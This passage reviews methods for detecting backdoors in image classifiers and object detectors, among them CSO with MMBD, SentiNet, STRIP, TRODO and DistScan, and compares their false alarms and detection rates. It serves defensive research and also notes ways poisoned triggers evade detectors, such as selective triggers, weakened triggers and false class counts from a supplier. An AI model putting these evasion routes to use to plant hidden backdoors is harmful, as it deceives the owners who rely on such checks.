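The first term is small if the features inside the mask are enough to recognise the class, and the second is large if the remaining features are not. The mask therefore selects the features the model uses to recognise that class.

While the detector searches, CSO adds a penalty for similarity to these features:

C_t(z) = average over x of max(0, cos(g(z), v * g(x)))

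The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Negative values count as 0, so the search may move in the opposite direction without a penalty. MMBD with CSO then maximises

s_t(z) − max over k ≠ t of s_k(z) − λ · C_t(z)

with λ set to 400. The detector still compares the margins of the classes afterwards.

Yang and colleagues also add the penalty to Neural Cleanse and to Xiang and colleagues' class-pair detector, which they call PT-RED. Both detectors apply the penalty to images carrying the current pattern, and still use the size of the mask or perturbation to detect a backdoor. A clean class should need a larger pattern than before, because the penalty discourages the easiest way of reaching that class. A fourth version maximises the logit of the class instead of the margin, but it generally detects fewer backdoors.

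### What CSO does to false alarms

The tests used CIFAR-10, a 43-class set of German traffic signs, and 40 classes from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues trained ten clean models and ten poisoned models per attack, then ran every detector five times on each model. They poisoned as few training images as possible while keeping the attack success rate high, which makes the backdoors hard to detect. The table gives the share of runs on clean models that raised a false alarm, and the share of runs that found both the target class and the trigger, a small patch that works on all source classes.

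| Detector | False alarms: CIFAR-10, signs, TinyImageNet | Patch trigger found: CIFAR-10, signs, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28%, 38%, 90% | 90%, 72%, 100% |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 30%, 26%, 72% | 100%, 82%, 100% |
| PT-RED | 38%, 58%, 0% | 0%, 44%, 40% |
| PT-RED with CSO | 28%, 34%, 0% | 54%, 42%, 56% |
| MMBD | 14%, 24%, 22% | 82%, 52%, 96% |
| MMBD with CSO | 4%, 14%, 12% | 92%, 78%, 98% |

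MMBD with CSO gives the best overall balance, with fewer false alarms and more detections on all three datasets. Neural Cleanse with CSO still flagged clean TinyImageNet models as backdoored in 72% of runs, although Yang and colleagues describe false positives as low for the CSO versions in general. Among other recent detectors, UNICORN raised false alarms in about half of the runs on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The original BTI-DBF always reports a backdoor, and it still flagged clean CIFAR-10 models in 60% of runs after Yang and colleagues added a strict threshold.

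These results help identify the cause of false alarms because CSO removes one suspected cause and leaves the rest of the detector unchanged. Over all three datasets, MMBD's false alarms fell from 30 of 150 runs to 15, so strong class features probably account for many of them. Neural Cleanse's fell only from 78 to 64. Either most of its false alarms have another cause, such as the decision rule, or the penalty was too weak to block the natural patterns. However, the 150 runs cover only 30 clean models, and repeated runs on the same model are not independent.

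Learning a separate mask for each class mainly helps MMBD with CSO find backdoors. On CIFAR-10, using a single mask for all classes lowered the false-alarm rate slightly, from 4% to 2%, but the method found fewer backdoors. The number of clean images had a larger effect on false alarms. With one image per class, the rate rose to 30%, twice that of ordinary MMBD, which uses no images. With five per class, the rate was 8%.

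### Where CSO misses backdoors

CSO works only if the trigger's features differ from those of the target class. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured images' average similarity to the target class on a scale from 0 to 1. The model assigned source images with the patch trigger to the target class, but they scored 0.32, less than the 0.39 for ordinary source images. Ordinary images of the target class scored 0.56 with each other. The assumption therefore seems sound for small patches.

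The assumption that a backdoor trigger doesn't move images towards the target class's features is less secure for Bpp, an attack that subtly reduces the number of colours in an image. Images with the Bpp trigger scored 0.63 for similarity to those features, compared with 0.26 for ordinary source images. This similarity is one reason MMBD with CSO found the backdoor in only 36% of runs on CIFAR-10. Another is that only 1% of the training data was poisoned. When Yang and colleagues poisoned 10%, the detection rate rose to 88%.

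They also attacked their own method, using 8-by-8-pixel pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog" and blending them into the image at different strengths. Detection stayed between 90% and 100%, even when the trigger's similarity to the target class reached 0.64, close to the 0.67 between ordinary dog pictures. This is reassuring but puzzling, because CSO should have suppressed such a trigger. The similarity measure may miss some difference that still makes the trigger detectable. The pieces were also smaller than the smallest dog trigger that Liu and colleagues tried, which EX-RAY detected every time, so we can't tell from this test how CSO would perform on the larger ones that defeated EX-RAY.

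An attack that trains the model to hide the difference between poisoned and clean images in its internal representations was better at evading detection. MMBD never detected it, and MMBD with CSO detected it in 40% of runs.

Selective triggers, which are meant to work only on images of certain classes, are also harder to detect. For a patch trigger with one source class on CIFAR-10, MMBD with CSO had a detection rate of 96%. Adding correctly labelled trigger images of other classes, as the TrojAI evaluators did, reduced the rate to 70%. When Yang and colleagues tripled the number of those images, it fell to 46%. On a vision transformer, the rate was 78% for the ordinary attack and 20% for the selective one.

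## Detectors that do not search for a patch

Most of the detectors described above compute a pattern against the model and then have to determine where it came from. Other detectors skip that search. SentiNet and STRIP check each incoming image while the model is in use, and they can easily mistake an adversarial patch for a planted trigger. Weight analysis, TRODO and DistScan examine the model as a whole. A patch is less likely to cause a false positive with these methods, but they compare the model with some reference, and a clean model can differ from the reference for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

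### SentiNet reacts to patches and triggers alike

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, set out to detect any small object that an attacker makes once and then uses on many images. This description covers both planted triggers and adversarial patches. For each incoming image, SentiNet goes through four steps:

1. Find the region that drives the prediction. SentiNet uses Grad-CAM, a method that turns the model's gradients into a heatmap of the areas that favour the predicted class.
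2. Remove ordinary objects from that region. SentiNet runs the model on separate segments of the image, notes the two other classes it recognises most confidently, and subtracts their heatmaps.
3. Paste the region onto clean test images, 100 in the experiments, and count how many change to the label of the suspicious image.
4. Fill the same region with an inert pattern such as random noise, paste it onto the same images, and record the model's average confidence.

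SentiNet uses the inert pattern because a large region can change the model's answer just by hiding the object underneath. If the model stays confident when the region contains noise but changes its answer when the region has its original content, the content caused the change. SentiNet fits a curve to the results for clean images and flags any image that lies too far outside it, so it needs no examples of attacks.

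Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two backdoored models and a clean one. For the clean model, an ImageNet classifier, they used Brown and colleagues' toaster patch, which covered about a quarter of the image. They also filmed a banana with and without a printed copy of the patch beside it.

| Model | Pattern | Attacks detected | Ordinary images reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored face recogniser | Square trigger | 99.2% | 0.3% |
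| Backdoored road-sign detector | Yellow flower | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Clean ImageNet classifier | Toaster patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Clean ImageNet classifier | Printed toaster patch | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The toaster patch fooled the clean classifier on 338 of 400 images, and SentiNet correctly flagged 333 of these as attacks. None of the detections was evidence of a backdoor, because the classifier did not have one.

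The detection rates for the square trigger and the toaster patch are almost equal, so an alarm says very little about which of them is in the image. Suppose an operator believes that one attack in ten uses a planted backdoor. After an alarm, the probability of a backdoor is

0.1 · 0.992 / (0.1 · 0.992 + 0.9 · 0.985) ≈ 0.101

which is practically what it was before. The two rates come from different models and tasks, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but SentiNet has no step that could favour one explanation over the other.

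SentiNet also flags some images that contain no attack. Chou and colleagues attribute the high false-positive rate for the road-sign detector to its coarse heatmaps, which probably include areas unrelated to the predicted class.

### What blending would do to a patch

STRIP never locates the pattern. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the incoming image with N clean images, usually 100, and run the model on every blend. For the nth blend they compute the entropy

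Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one class, and about 3.3 if it considers ten classes equally likely. STRIP averages the N values and reports a trigger if the average, H, is no higher than a limit. The user sets the limit from clean images alone, for example at the value that only 1% of them should fall below.

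H measures how spread out the model's predicted probabilities are for each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes. If the model gave "cat" a probability of 1 for one blend and "dog" a probability of 1 for the next, H would be 0 even though the predictions differ. A model that is overconfident on blended images would give low values for ordinary pictures too. Since the limit comes from the same model, it would also fall, and the main error would be missed triggers.

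In a test on CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, clean images had an average H of 0.97, and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate was 0.28. None of the 2,000 images with the trigger scored above 0.00000001. Gao and colleagues conclude from such results that constant predictions can occur only if the model is poisoned and the image contains the trigger.

That conclusion overlooks universal patches. Suppose a patch on a clean classifier still dominates a share q of the blends, where the entropy is close to 0, and has no effect on the rest, where it averages 0.97 as usual. Then

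H ≈ (1 − q) · 0.97

and H reaches the limit of 0.28 when q is about 71%. On these assumptions, a patch would set off STRIP if it survived roughly seven blends in ten. A patch that works on 90% of ordinary images may not manage this, because blending fades it and adds features of a second picture. Brown and colleagues optimised their patch for changes of position, size and angle, which does not prepare it for fading. An attacker could include blended images in the optimisation to make the patch sturdier, or leave them out to avoid STRIP.

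Gao and colleagues found that STRIP detects triggers up to 90% transparent. But they had trained each model on triggers as transparent as the ones they tested, so we cannot infer from this result how well an opaque patch would work when faded.

The best available measurement is the test mentioned earlier, in which STRIP missed many of Tao and colleagues' natural patches. However, it must have flagged more than 80% of the patched images for 3 of their 20 clean classifiers, so near-constant predictions do occur in clean models. For the other 17, it could have flagged anywhere from many of the patched images to almost none.

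How low the entropy is can't distinguish planted triggers from adversarial patches, because planted triggers vary too much. The small CIFAR-10 trigger scored very close to zero, but another of Gao and colleagues' triggers reached 0.005. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes a way of deliberately weakening a trigger, after which the entropies of triggered and clean images overlap.

*Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) gives STRIP's detection rate as 96% on CIFAR-10, but only 74% on German traffic signs and 63% on a set of clothing pictures. Gao and colleagues had missed no triggers on the same traffic-sign dataset. According to the 2021 paper, blending changes the whole image, which can weaken the trigger. H therefore measures how well a pattern withstands blending, so STRIP can mistake an adversarial patch that withstands it for a planted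 trigger and miss a planted trigger that does not.

### Trying the pattern on another model

SentiNet isolates the suspicious region, so after an alarm the operator can paste that region onto other images, while STRIP leaves the operator with only the complete image. The operator can run either through a second model, and the result is better evidence of the pattern's origin than the alarm was.

Looking at the pattern is less helpful. In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues (2022) trained an image generator on 945 photographs of flowers and searched its output for flowers that fool clean classifiers. One flower made a clean classifier label 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images "pineapple". In a survey of 250 people, these patches scored 90% for naturalness, compared with 12% for patches made by Brown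 and colleagues' method. The planted trigger in the road-sign detector that SentiNet inspected was also a flower.

A planted trigger should work only on models that learned it, but an adversarial patch made for one model may work on others, because models trained for the same task often share weaknesses. Doan and colleagues made a flower patch for each of six clean ImageNet classifiers and tried each patch on the other five. The table gives the share of 100 images that each patch caused a classifier to label as any wrong class.

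| Patch made for | On that classifier | On the other five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet50 | 97% | 63–78% | 72% |
| Inception V3 | 91% | 46–80% | 60% |
| MnasNet | 87% | 47–74% | 60% |
| ResNet18 | 80% | 45–64% | 54% |
| VGG16 | 91% | 38–70% | 51% |
| SqueezeNet | 99% | 36–51% | 45% |

These figures overstate the patches' effect, because the classifiers also make mistakes without a patch. SqueezeNet gets about 42% of ordinary images wrong. The ResNet18 patch raises this to 64%, so it causes errors on only about 38% of the images SqueezeNet would otherwise get right. The lowest figure in the table is 36%, on WideResNet50, compared with about 25% for flowers chosen at random.

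Doan and colleagues also counted every wrong answer, whereas an investigator would want to know whether the second model gives the *same* wrong answer as the first. That is harder, but Tao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 patches caused it most of the time.

Success on a second model is therefore stronger evidence of an adversarial patch than failure is of a planted trigger. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of adversarial patches work on an independently trained model, but only 5% of planted triggers do. If the pattern works on the second model, the odds shift by a factor of 12 towards a patch. If it fails, they shift by a factor of only 2.4 towards a planted trigger, because 40% of patches would fail too.

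Two exceptions could mislead the investigator. Both models may have learned the backdoor from the same poisoned dataset and so not be independent. The attacker may also have built the trigger from features of the target class, as with Liu and colleagues' dog pictures, which often worked on clean models too.

A sharper comparison would use a trusted copy, either the original model from before a supplier adapted it or a model the owner trained on verified data with the same design and settings. If the pattern works on the suspect model but fails on the copy, the difference is probably due to something that happened to the suspect model. An experiment would have to establish how often this inference is correct. Two clean training runs can differ by chance, so a patch may work on one model and fail on the other. Using several copies would help, as would checking that patches made for the copies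 usually work on the suspect model.

An owner with an equally good trusted copy has little reason to use the suspect model. The comparison is more useful after an incident, when the owner needs to know whether to stop trusting the supplier, or when the copy is too old or inaccurate to use instead.

### Weight analysis and its reference models

Weight analysis, which did very well in TrojAI's Round 11, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model on any images.

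Such a detector needs a baseline for what normal weights look like. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when a set of reference models is available. It is much less effective on large, complex models, where a backdoor's traces are too slight to stand out statistically. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially once the models grew larger.

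A detector can raise false alarms if its reference models differ from the model under inspection. Suppose a detector computes one number from the weights, and the developer sets the limit so that 5% of the clean reference models exceed it. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the limit is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. If training clean models with other settings raises the number by one standard deviation on average, about 26% of those models will exceed the limit. If it raises the number by two standard deviations, about 64% will. The false alarms in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* came from a difference of this kind, a lower learning rate.

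TrojAI's teams could avoid much of this problem because their labelled models were trained in the same way as the hidden ones. To train a similar collection, an owner would need the supplier's data and settings, or close equivalents. Reese and colleagues also report that techniques often failed when the teams moved them from one type of AI to another, such as from images to language, and needed a lot of work to adapt.

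Natural weaknesses could also mislead weight analysis. A model may learn to associate cows with grass, an example from Reese and colleagues, and it stores that association in its weights just as it would a planted one. An unusually strong association might leave a trace similar to a backdoor's. A detector trained on labelled examples can learn to ignore such associations only if the clean reference models contain them.

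### TRODO and unfamiliar images

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2024) presents TRODO, a detector that tests how easily a model's confidence rises on images that belong to none of its classes. Like maximum-margin detection, TRODO relies on the idea that a poisoned model overfits to its trigger. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that this overfitting leaves "blind spots", regions where the model wrongly classifies unfamiliar images as familiar ones.

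TRODO first makes unfamiliar images by heavily distorting a few clean training images. If none are available, a version called TRODO-Zero distorts pictures from another collection. The detector records the highest probability that the model gives to any class. It then changes each image by gradient steps to raise this probability, while keeping the total change within a radius ε. The model's score is the average increase:

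S = average of [p_max(x*) − p_max(x)]

where x is the unfamiliar image, x* is the altered one, and p_max is the highest class probability. A high S suggests a backdoor.

TRODO uses a surrogate, a model known to be clean, to set both ε and the limit for S. It chooses ε so that the surrogate's average confidence rises to 0.5. With ten classes, a model's confidence is about 0.1 on an image it cannot classify at all, so S should be about 0.4 for the surrogate. If the same changes raised a poisoned model's confidence to 0.85, S would be 0.75. To set the limit, TRODO fits a curve to the surrogate's scores for individual images and picks a value that the largest of 50 scores has a 95% chance of staying below. For a normal curve, that is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean.

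This limit is strict, but it reflects only how much images differ on one clean model, not how much clean models differ from one another. A clean model might respond more strongly to small changes than the surrogate does because of its design or training data alone, and it could then score high on nearly every image.

TRODO therefore only partly avoids confusing ordinary adversarial vulnerability with a backdoor. It alters each image separately instead of searching for a single patch that works on many images, but it still treats a strong response to adversarial changes as suspicious. Clean models respond to these changes too, so TRODO depends on poisoned models responding much more strongly.

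Mirzaei and colleagues designed TRODO partly for adversarially trained models. Reese and colleagues linked adversarial training to misjudged clean models in one TrojAI round. Adversarially trained models resist small changes to familiar images, which can hide the signs that other detectors use. They are still vulnerable to changes in unfamiliar images, so Mirzaei and colleagues expect clean and poisoned models to still differ. But clean adversarially trained models are vulnerable in the same way, so if the surrogate had ordinary training and the inspected model had adversarial training, the training method could cause a difference in S. A surrogate trained the same way would be a fairer comparison, but the owner may not know how the supplier trained the model.

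In tests that included eight kinds of attack and TrojAI models, TRODO classified 90.7% of models correctly when it had some clean training images, and TRODO-Zero classified 79.4% correctly. Both false alarms and missed backdoors lower accuracy, so if half of the models were clean, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 19% for TRODO and from 0% to about 41% for TRODO-Zero.

### DistScan and the mix of predicted classes

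DistScan comes closest to avoiding adversarial patterns altogether, because it runs the model only on clean images. It works on object detectors, which propose many boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and then discard duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, count the classes of the proposed boxes before this step. In a clean model, the mix of proposed classes should resemble the mix in the training data. They found that poisoning shifts the proposed mix even when no trigger is present.

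DistScan ignores boxes with low confidence, turns the remaining counts into shares B, and compares them with the shares R in the training data. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JS(B, R) = ½ Σ B log₂(B / M) + ½ Σ R log₂(R / M), where M = (B + R) / 2

which is 0 if the two mixes are identical. DistScan reports a backdoor if the divergence is above a limit.

An invented example with three classes gives an idea of the scale, and of what can go wrong.

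| | People | Cars | Dogs | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Clean model, similar test images | 55% | 33% | 12% | 0.002 |
| Poisoned model, similar test images | 40% | 25% | 35% | 0.069 |
| Clean model, test images from a busy street | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.019 |

With a limit of 0.01, DistScan would wrongly flag the clean model in the last row as backdoored because the test images contain more people. Wang and colleagues recognise that an uneven mix of classes can shift the result without a backdoor. They try to prevent this by matching the test images to what the model's classifier saw during training, so some detectors get complete scenes and others get cropped pictures of single objects.

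DistScan does not need the training data, but it does need the number of training objects in each class, which normally comes from the supplier. Wrong counts would have the same effect as unsuitable test images. An honest supplier could make a clean model look poisoned by giving the counts for an earlier version of the dataset. A dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor by reporting counts that match the poisoned model's predictions.

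Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on 288 models, covering two detector designs, two datasets and three attacks in which one trigger disrupts the detection of objects throughout the scene. Its average accuracy was 97.0%, about 27 percentage points higher than that of the best existing method they could apply. If half the models in each test were clean, its average false-positive rate was at most about 6%.

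That figure is for favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues set each detector's limit to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the models they were testing, which an owner with one unknown model cannot do. They also tried choosing the limit from clean models only, which is more realistic but still requires a set of comparable clean models. They kept only poisoned models whose attack almost completely disrupted detection. Weaker backdoors might shift the mix of classes less, and a limit low enough to catch them would wrongly report more clean models as backdoored.
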